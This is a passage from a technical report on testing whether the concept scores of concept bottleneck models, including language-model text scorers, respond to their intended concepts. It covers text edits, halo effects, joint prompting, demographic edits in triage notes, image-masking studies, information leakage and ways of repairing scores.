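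The word effect is 8.9 points in both rows, and the gap between toxic and non-toxic comments is 45.6 points in both columns. Haiku therefore responds mostly to toxicity, or to something that goes with it, but also to the pronoun. The 45.6-point gap is weaker evidence than the 8.9-point effect because the toxic and non-toxic comments are not edited versions of each other. The opposite edit, from "they" to "you", raised the share of flagged non-toxic replies from 9.8% to 14.6%.

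Swapping pronouns by rule can produce odd sentences, such as "Dude, are they stalking him?", but the result was similar when another model paraphrased the replies. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those that avoided it. Even among comments in which no rater had marked any toxicity or insult, the share that Haiku flagged rose from 8.3% with no second-person word to 42.9% with four or more. The pattern therefore can't be explained much by the edit changing the concept, as it would if insulting people to their faces is more toxic than insulting them behind their backs.

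An error like this can create a false finding about something else, such as how toxicity changes deeper in a thread. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread address someone as "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling slightly. In a 5% sample, rewriting "you" removed two-thirds of this distortion.

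Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied the opposite case, in which the word stays the same but its meaning varies. They used an existing dataset of 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use with pride or affection. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged all of these reclaimed uses as harmful, along with nearly all the hostile ones. Across the systems they tested, agreement with annotators from those groups ranged from a kappa of −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30.

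Some of the disagreement may arise because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a post may not show, and because WildGuard's developers designed it for conversations with chatbots, rather than from the text itself. The study also can't show that the slur itself caused the flags, because it didn't include versions of the posts without the slur.

For another moderation model, ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang also added a rule to the prompt that reclaimed language does not break the policy. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. A similar rule for restaurant reviews, such as "ignore rudeness by other diners", might lower the scores of real complaints too, so the tester should score all four texts again after adding it.

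### Tone and large errors in one direction

In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) had GPT models read about 10,000 baseball fans' written comments and predict their overall ratings of a game, from 0 to 10. With the best of four combinations of prompt and model, about three in ten predictions were off by two points or more, and 86% of these were too low. One fan wrote "The game was exciting and we won!!" and then described a very unpleasant experience with a vendor. The fan rated the game 8, and the model predicted 4.

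Part of this pattern arises because nearly half the fans gave a 9 or a 10, and no prediction can be two points above either. But without those fans, about 80% of the large errors were still underestimates. The predictions were within one point for 86% of comments that had only positive keywords and for 44% of those that had only negative ones.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their data can't fully separate. The models may have learned from reviews that negative words go with low ratings, and so give complaints too much weight. Or fans may not say in their comments how much a complaint mattered to them. A longer prompt that included an instruction not to penalise isolated complaints too heavily reduced the average shortfall only from 0.96 to 0.83 points. Asking people to guess the ratings from the same comments would help separate the two explanations. If they also guessed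 4 for the fan who met the unpleasant vendor, the problem would be information missing from the comment.

The correct concept score depends only on the text, so missing information does not justify a wrong score. The tester can change a text's tone, for example by adding that it rained and the reviewer missed a train to a review that calls the waiter "polite but slow". It is an off-target response if the scorer then rates the complaint about slowness as more serious, by more than the variation between repeated scorings of the same text can explain.

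### Halo effects and prestige

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when one impression influences a person's ratings of separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human raters back to 1920. Language models can show a similar effect when a text mentions a prestigious name.

In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a model read two business descriptions and chose which business was more likely to succeed. The researchers added "Peter Thiel backs this model", the same sentence about Elon Musk, or the same sentence about Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors. The famous names shifted the model's choices by 12.7 and 13.2 percentage points relative to Kazemi's.

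The paper treats this as a halo effect, but a famous backer may make a business more likely to succeed. Asking which description was better written would have avoided this problem, because the backer has no bearing on the writing. The experiment also used only one pair of descriptions, one unknown name and 20 runs per name, and "this model" in the added sentence could refer to either business. Wang and Song used far more names and found that fame raised ratings by only 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 10 for job applicants with little else in their favour.

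The preregistered audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) compared the halo effect in language models and trained human raters. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. Essays that are good in one way tend to be good in others, so correlated grades alone would not show a halo effect. The audit therefore used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each skill's difficulty, then measured how strongly the leftover parts of the grades correlated across skills.

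This correlation averaged 0.26 for the language models and 0.15 for the trained raters, and the gap only just exceeded the minimum of 0.10 set in advance. But the human figure came from English essays graded on different traits. In a later check, language models graded those English essays on the same traits, and the comparison reversed:

| Essay set | Language models (median) | The two human raters |
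|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The audit doesn't settle whether language models show more halo than trained people do. The check was not preregistered and took place after the first result was known. The measure is also unstable. Correlations for the same human raters were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the language models. There is therefore no good evidence that language models show more halo, though they may still show some.

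Two other preregistered predictions in the audit failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change the ranking of the models by more than chance would. The second was that new versions of a model would grade more harshly or leniently but agree with people as well as before, and agreement changed in four of the five updates.

A tester could use an edit to measure halo without a statistical model of essay quality. The tester would add grammatical mistakes to an essay without changing its argument, then check whether the grade for the argument falls.

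### Links created by scoring concepts together

The language models in the essay audit gave all five grades in one reply. This can link the grades, because each part of a model's reply depends on what it has already written. For example, if a model scores a restaurant review for food first and then for service, the service score depends on both the review and the food score. An edit that lowers the food score can then lower the service score too, even if the model would have scored the service correctly if asked for that score alone.

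In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now old models, rate summaries of news articles. GPT-4 rated coherence and then, in the same reply, consistency with the article. Its two ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. This doesn't show how much of the correlation came from rating both in one reply, since GPT-4 might also have confused the two qualities when rating them separately. In a more direct test, which varied the order of the questions, GPT-3.5's coherence ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.400 when coherence came first and 0.368 when it came fourth.

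The problem persists in newer models. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on up to ten criteria in one prompt with its verdicts on each criterion alone. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same full set of verdicts both ways in only 36% of cases, although its verdicts agreed at least 98% of the time when the prompt didn't change. About 89% of the individual verdicts matched, but a single different verdict is enough to make a set differ. If the verdicts on ten criteria each had an independent 89% chance of matching, all ten would match only about 31% of the time.

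A changed verdict may be better or worse than the original. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges of text and images and found that asking about all criteria together generally made them less sensitive to cases in which one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another. Halo does the most harm in these cases. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), using a separate prompt for each criterion didn't make twelve judges more accurate on average. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate prompts lowered their macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all possible answers equally, by 3.0 points. Without reasons, the scores differed by only 0.2 points.

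In an exploratory test in the essay audit, asking about each skill separately cut the median halo of the six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. If each prompt contains only the text and one question, and the model has no memory of the other prompts, one score can't influence another. Any remaining link between the scores must then come from the text or from how the model reads it.

A tester can look for the source of an off-target response by comparing joint and separate prompts. Suppose that criticising the food raises the service-complaint score by 3 points when one prompt asks about both concepts, but by 1 point when each concept has its own prompt. Joint scoring then accounts for about 2 of the 3 points, and tone or expectation for the rest. Separate prompts require more model calls, so a bottleneck with 30 concepts needs 30 calls per text. A developer who uses a joint prompt to reduce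 the number of calls should test that prompt, because it is part of the scorer.

### Demographic descriptions in medical notes

Some edits add a fact about a person that should not change the score. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had ten open models read 352 records of children's visits to an emergency department and rate their urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then added one line to each record, stating a detail such as the patient's race, language or insurance. In the prompt, they instructed the models not to base the rating on such details.

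Before adding anything, they ran each model five times on the same records. One model gave the same answer all five times for only 3.7% of them, so they excluded it. For another, Qwen2.5-7B, which was perfectly repeatable, these are the percentages of ratings that changed after a line about language:

| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
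| Not English, needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.1 | 25.9 |

Even "English" changed almost a fifth of the ratings, although it gives no medical information and many readers would have assumed it anyway. Much of the 25.9% may therefore be a response to any added line rather than to the need for an interpreter. The fair comparison is between the two lines, which differ in a way that is mostly hidden in the totals, because the model raised the urgency more than three times as often for patients who needed an interpreter.

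Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should affect the urgency rating. When the record said that the child was having a seizure, Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 85.8% of cases. A version of the model they had trained on triage records did so in every case, yet it changed only 6.3% of its ratings after "English" and 5.4% after the line about an interpreter. Without the seizure test, these low rates might have meant only that the model ignored added lines.

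It is sometimes hard to decide which facts should matter. A note about concerns for the child's safety at home led Qwen2.5-7B to raise the urgency in 33.0% of cases, and a doctor might well agree. Aljohani and colleagues left such facts out of their overall measure of bias.

### When related concepts should move together

Bad food and bad service often go together in restaurants, so a scorer may link them. It is fair to penalise the scorer for this if the link comes only from the scorer, but not if the text itself links them.

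"The lobster was cold because the waiter forgot it" complains about both the food and the service, so deleting it should lower both scores, and neither change is an error. "The lobster was tasteless" says nothing about the service, so adding or deleting it should leave the service score unchanged, even if tasteless lobster and bad service often occur together. The tester can tell these cases apart by asking readers to mark the words that support each score. If an edit changes words that support both scores, both should change.

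Some cases are harder because the rest of a text can affect what a remark means. "The waiter was quite a character" probably sounds affectionate in a happy review and like a complaint in an angry one. Changing the verdict on the food may therefore change how people read the remark about the waiter, and the score should change with their reading. If 20% of readers see a complaint in the original review and 60% see one after the edit, the scorer's probability of "complaint" should rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A rise to 0.9 would be 0.3 too high. If the remark is "the waiter was rude to us", the edit should hardly change the readers' answers or the score.

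Guessing from related concepts often makes a scorer more accurate on average. Image models can gain in the same way by using one part of a bird's body to guess another. In the invented set of 100 reviews near the start of this report, a scorer that copied the food verdict would be right about the service 80 times. But it would miss all ten reviews that combine good food with bad service, and a manager who already knows where the food is good would want the service score mainly to find those ten.

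## What the tests mean for a concept bottleneck

A score that doesn't track its concept damages the whole bottleneck, because the label predictor, which turns the scores into a final prediction, learns from the scores without access to their names. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, give the example of a "curved beak" score that actually responds to a bird's species. The label predictor learns to treat this score as evidence of species, so if a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, the predictor still uses the new value as evidence of species.

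### When a correction makes a prediction worse

Take the 100 invented reviews from the start of this report again, and suppose that customers begin at five stars, take off two for bad food and take off one for bad service. A bottleneck has two scores. Its food score is always right, but its "service complaint" score depends only on the review's overall tone, from 0 for the happiest reviews to 1 for the angriest:

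| Review complains about | Number | Stars | Food score | "Service complaint" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Service only | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Food only | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A linear label predictor fitted to these reviews will learn

stars = 5 − 3 × ("service complaint" score) − 0 × (food score)

This is right for all 100 reviews. But the weights suggest that customers care only about the service, when they actually care twice as much about the food.

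The lobster review belongs in the second row. A manager who reads about the rude waiter will think the service score of 0.33 is too low and raise it to 1, and the prediction will fall from the correct four stars to two. For a review that complains only about the food, the manager will lower the service score from 0.67 to 0, and the prediction will rise from three stars to five. Correcting every service score makes 20 perfect predictions wrong by two stars each. If the score had tracked service complaints, the label predictor would have learned weights of −2 for food and −1 for service, and the manager's corrections would have done no harm.

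*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a check that would catch this. It replaces all the concept scores with the true values and measures the model's accuracy again. If the label predictor relies on the concepts' meanings, accuracy should not fall, but here it would fall from 100% to 80%. The check needs correct labels but no text edits. An edit test can also show which score is wrong and what that score responds to, which this check can't.

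Another option is to fit the label predictor on the correct concept values instead of the scorer's output. It then learns the weights −2 and −1, and corrections work as people expect. But predictions get worse for reviews that nobody corrects. The lobster review, with a tone score of 0.33, now gets a prediction of 4.67 stars instead of 4, and a review that complains only about the food gets 2.33 instead of 3.

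Correcting a bottleneck's concept values doesn't always improve its accuracy. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a bottleneck classified invented robots correctly 84.5% of the time. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised this to 91.8% with perfect values and 88.6% with an expert's values, but lowered it to 83.9% with a language model's. When the expert corrected every uncertain concept, accuracy was only 86.0%. These results mainly show that the person or model making the corrections can be wrong too.

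A single successful correction is weak evidence that a score measures what its name suggests. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a restaurant review for which a text bottleneck got "waiting time" and "waiting area" wrong. The final prediction became correct when ChatGPT's concept values replaced the bottleneck's. A score that measures tone could produce the same result, since lowering a complaint score raises the predicted rating whatever the score measures. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing real corrections with the same number of corrections applied to the wrong concepts, to check that any improvement depends on the concepts' meaning.

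### Tests inside text bottlenecks

Very few published tests seem to edit a text and then check the concept scores of a text bottleneck. Most tests of bottlenecks instead change the scores and check the final label. In *ReCBM* (2026), for example, a "counterfactual edit" reverses a concept's predicted value and leaves the input unchanged. *CBM-Bench* (2026) sets more and more concept scores to zero and records how quickly accuracy falls. Such tests show whether the label predictor uses a score, but not whether the score tracks its concept in the text.

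*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests text edits on models that describe an image in a caption and then classify the caption. Adding one phrase typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. But the test measured only the effect on the final label, and the added phrase was a strong hint at the answer.

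The closest test in a text classifier is in *Gated Concept Adapters*, from November 2026. Its model extracts a set of numbers from several layers of a language model and predicts from those numbers alone. The numbers have no assigned meanings during training. Afterward, other language models name each number based on the phrases that activate it most.

For a version that detects toxic comments, the paper reports two kinds of test. One sets the numbers that most support a "toxic" verdict to zero. This lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 when the test removed equally many at random, so the label predictor clearly uses them. The other swaps identity terms in the comments, which shifted the log odds of toxicity by 0.448 on average, enough to turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.61. This test does edit the text, but it measures the change in the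 toxicity output, not in the concept numbers. Those numbers are named only after training, so it would also be hard to decide in advance how each should respond.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes the same gap for bottlenecks in general, saying they lack "a systematic way to assess whether concepts are learned as intended". It also reports that bottlenecks trained on random words instead of meaningful concepts still classified images much better than chance.

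CEBaB already provides the material for a text test. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) evaluates its models on CEBaB but uses the aspect labels for a reasoning task. Klein came close to the missing test by scoring edited CEBaB reviews with probes, but the probes were not part of a bottleneck.

A test inside a bottleneck can also show how much each wrong response matters. If the label predictor is linear and gives concept j the weight w_j, then an edit e changes the prediction by

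the sum over all concepts j of w_j × Δ(e, j)

where Δ(e, j) is the change in concept j's score. Scorer B from the earlier worked example responded to the removal of the rude waiter by raising the food and decor scores by 1 each and lowering the service complaint by 3. Suppose each point is worth 0.1 stars. The prediction then rises by 0.5 stars, of which 0.2 come from the food and decor, which the edit didn't touch. An off-target response in a concept with a weight near zero would hardly matter to the prediction, though it would still mislead anyone who read the score.

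### Hiding parts of a bird

The best direct evidence about bottlenecks comes from experiments on photographs. Saralajew and colleagues trained models to score the same 112 bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used, then blurred the part of the bird that each attribute describes. If a score depends on the right part of the image, it should fall more when that part is blurred than when something else is.

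They tested two models. One computed each score from small patches of the image, 33 pixels on each side, so that no score could depend on the whole bird at once. The other was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and predicts the species from the lists. These are the average results:

| | Local model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
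| Range of the scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fall when the right part was blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| How much more than with a random mask | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| How much more than with an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Hiding an unrelated part of the bird lowered the local model's scores by about 0.28, nearly two-thirds as much as hiding the right part, although the model looks good when compared with random masks. The effect also differed greatly between parts, which the average doesn't show. Blurring the head lowered scores for the head's attributes by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered scores for that part's attributes by only 0.135.

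Saralajew and colleagues trace this to Koh and colleagues' species-wide labels, which a model can predict from any part that identifies the species, such as the head. When they trained the local model on labels for individual photographs instead, the share of body attributes whose strongest patch was near the body rose from 18% to 46%, while the share of head attributes whose strongest patch was near the head fell from 80% to 59%. The labels therefore determined which evidence the model used, even when it was restricted to small patches.

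In the concept embedding model, blurring a part changed the predicted species in almost a fifth of cases, but the score for that part's attribute fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone watching the scores could not have told from them why the prediction changed. This fall is not directly comparable with the other model's, because the two models used different scales and different sets of images.

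These results agree with earlier ones. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of images and measured how much each concept's score changed. For a standard bottleneck on the bird photographs, scores changed by 0.113 on average when they hid the relevant part and 0.107 when they hid an irrelevant one. For a bottleneck that got its concepts from a language model, the figures were 0.053 and 0.052. The gap was wider for photographs of everyday scenes, at 0.144 and 0.095. In one example, a model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail with the tail hidden. Raman and colleagues attribute this to the model inferring the colour from the head or body.

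They also prove that a scorer can be accurate without looking at its concept. Suppose there are s other cues, each present in at least a share β of the inputs, and each right about the concept at least 1 − α of the time when it is present. Some scorer that uses only these cues then has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

The last term is the chance that none of the cues is present, if they occur independently. With ten cues, each present in 30% of inputs and right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. A scorer could therefore be about 92% accurate about rude waiters without using any text about the waiter.

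### From image regions to text

The effect of the labels probably carries over to text, at least for scorers that developers train. If the training labels for a concept depend on the final label, the scorer can learn to predict the final label and ignore the concept. Sun and colleagues' correction creates this risk because it uses each text's class to set its concept targets. A language model that only follows a prompt hasn't had this training, so its errors need another explanation, such as tone or prior belief. The sizes of the drops in the bird experiments don't carry over to text, since they depend on the models and the scales.

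Text allows a cleaner test than images in one way. A bird whose tail is hidden in a picture still has a tail, so a model's prediction of "brown" may be correct even though the picture no longer supports it. But if an editor deletes the complaint from a review, a score of "yes" is wrong because the review no longer contains a complaint.

Text is harder to test in other ways. The evidence for a complaint may be spread over three sentences or only implied, so it is harder to isolate than a region of an image. Deleting a clause can also change how people read the next one, whereas blurring a bird's tail doesn't change how its beak looks. Raman and colleagues set aside concepts that depend on the whole input, because every part of the input is relevant to them. Many text concepts depend on the whole input, including sarcasm, formality and overall tone. To test those, an editor has to rewrite the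 text rather than hide part of it.

### Whether correlated evidence is a defect

A score leaks if it helps predict the final label more than the true concept would. The tone-reading score leaks badly because it determines the stars in all 100 reviews, whereas knowing only whether each review complains about the service would not reveal the quality of the food. Debole and colleagues measure leakage similarly, by training one classifier on the scores and another on the true concept values and comparing their accuracy.

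*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes most researchers' view that leakage is a fault, even though Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote the paper with Raman. It points out that lists of concepts are almost never complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles from a list without "scales" can be accurate only if it gets information about scales elsewhere. Preventing all leakage would make the model much less accurate, and its explanations would still be incomplete because the list is.

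An experiment with only 22 bird attributes supports this. A strict model predicted the species from the 22 attribute scores alone, while a leaky model could also use 500 unnamed numbers. The strict model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly and the leaky model 73.3%, though their attribute scores were about equally accurate (AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937). The leaky model also gained more from corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, so the leaky model seems to have used the named attributes in much the same way as the strict one.

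This worked only because the leaky model's training penalised errors it made when all the attribute scores had their true values. Without this penalty, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections. On this account, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for what the list of concepts leaves out, and if whatever matters about a listed concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes.

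This argument supports putting extra information in a separate part of the model. It doesn't justify a "service complaint" score that also picks up tone, because correcting that score destroys the information about tone. A separate score for overall tone wouldn't be enough, because overall tone already reflects the service complaint. The label predictor could use the tone score and ignore the service score, and correcting the service score would then have no effect. The extra score would have to measure the tone of everything except the service.

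The experiment also evaluated the attribute scores by their agreement with labels, but a score based on correlated cues can also agree with labels. The experiment therefore shows that a leaky model can respond well to corrections, but not that the model's scores track their concepts.

Raman and colleagues respond to the more general view that using correlations is a benefit. They agree that correlations can make scores accurate, but argue that the scores then reflect the correlations instead of the concept, and are more likely to fail when something irrelevant changes. Saralajew and colleagues take a middle position. They don't count every gain from leakage as a defect, but want its source identified before anyone credits it to the concepts.

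Concept bottlenecks are meant for people who want to read or correct the concept scores. A score that depends on correlated evidence is defective for those uses, however well the model predicts, so in most cases it needs repair. If the model only has to predict ratings for more reviews of the same kind, correlated evidence is useful and there is little reason to remove it.

### Repairing or replacing a score

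The simplest response to a failed test is to drop the concept and fit the label predictor again. In the invented reviews, fitting the stars to the food score alone gives

stars = 4.83 − 2.58 × (food score)

The weight on food should be −2, but it is more negative because bad food now also stands in for bad service. Dropping a score can therefore distort the meaning of the remaining weights. Setting the score to zero without refitting is much worse, since the original formula would then predict five stars for every review. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a way to estimate the result of retraining a model without a concept, which saves time if the scorer is a large trained network. If the scorer is a prompted language model and the label predictor is a regression, refitting takes seconds.

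A developer can also discard individual labels. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this for images, keeping a concept label only if an object detector's confidence is above a calibrated threshold. The method's mathematical guarantee covers how distinctive, comprehensive and varied the remaining concepts are on average, but doesn't limit how often a remaining label is false.

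Redefining the concept is better if the score measures something useful under the wrong name. Renaming the score that tracks tone "overall dissatisfaction" would make the name accurate, and its weight of −3 would no longer mislead anyone about the service, but the manager would lose the service score. If edits show that a scorer responds to rude waiters but not slow ones, the developer can narrow the name to "complains about rudeness" or add slowness to the instructions. Either way, the new definition changes which edits are target edits, so the developer has to test the score again.

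Requiring the scorer to quote its evidence makes some errors easy to catch. A program can reject a "yes" if the quoted words don't appear in the review, and a person can quickly see that "we missed our train" is not a complaint about the service. But a scorer can still choose its answer based on the review's tone and then find a suitable quotation. A stricter design uses one call to the model to extract every passage about the service and a second call to score those passages without access to the rest of the review. The tone of the other sentences then can't affect the second call, though it may still affect which passages the first call selects. Separating the passages from the review also removes context that a reader might need to interpret an ambiguous remark.

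Some evidence suggests that deleting irrelevant text works better than telling a model to ignore it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* describes a system that asks a model a question, deletes any text the model's explanation didn't credit, and asks again. The researchers tested it on questions containing a hint that had swayed the model's answer. The correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for one Qwen model and from 0.335 to 0.924 for a Gemma model. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised the correlation only to 0.475 and 0.574, respectively. These results are for explanations of answers, so the benefit for concept scores remains to be tested.

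Letting the scorer answer "not stated" helps only if the label predictor can use that answer. The Text Bottleneck Model's scale gives "not stated" and mixed remarks the same score, so a better design has two inputs, one for whether the review mentions the service and one for whether it complains about it. A scorer may still guess when "not stated" is an option, as GPT-5.6 Luna did about people with famous names, so removal edits are still necessary.

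### Training on edited pairs

Developers who can train their scorer can teach it from edits directly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* does this for reward models. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as being factual, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. If s₁ and s₂ are the reward model's scores for two answers, it estimates the probability that the first is better as

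P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

When an edit has made one answer better, training pushes this probability towards 1 for the better answer. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer fits that question, so training pushes the probability towards 0.5, which means equal scores. This discourages the model from rewarding side effects of the edits, such as greater length. Training on both kinds of pair raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

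The same idea would suit a concept scorer. A review and a copy without its service complaint should get different scores for "complains about the service". They should get the same score for "complains about the parking" if neither mentions parking. A scorer that had only learned to recognise edited texts would fail on the parking question. The rewrites in the reward-model study were imperfect, and the researchers kept mainly the pairs on which an earlier reward model was wrong or had low confidence. These pairs are informative, but they may include more faulty edits than average, because a faulty edit can also cause errors or low confidence.

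Once a scorer has trained on a set of edits, its results on them no longer show whether it tracks the concept, because it may have memorised the pairs or learned the habits of whoever wrote them. For example, if the editing model always makes reviews shorter and more polished when it removes a complaint, the scorer can learn that short, polished reviews don't contain complaints.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, the researchers trained the toxicity model, then added a small set of adjustable weights, or gates, to its concept numbers. They trained the gates partly to reduce the average movement after identity swaps, which fell from 0.448 to 0.236, while accuracy fell slightly. This result shows that the training achieved that goal, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to other edits, such as replacing "you" with "they".

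Choosing a prompt by its test results is a mild form of training. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 50 target edits, and every prompt has a true sensitivity of 0.7. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 0.82 by chance alone. Reporting that figure would overstate the scorer's sensitivity, even though no model was fitted to the edits.

A fair test therefore needs edits that were not used to train the scorer or choose its prompt. They should come from different reviews and, if possible, from a different editor. Holding back a whole type of edit also helps. For example, a scorer trained on removals and reversals can be tested on negations. If it has learned only what a removed complaint looks like, it is likely to score "the waiter was not rude" wrongly.
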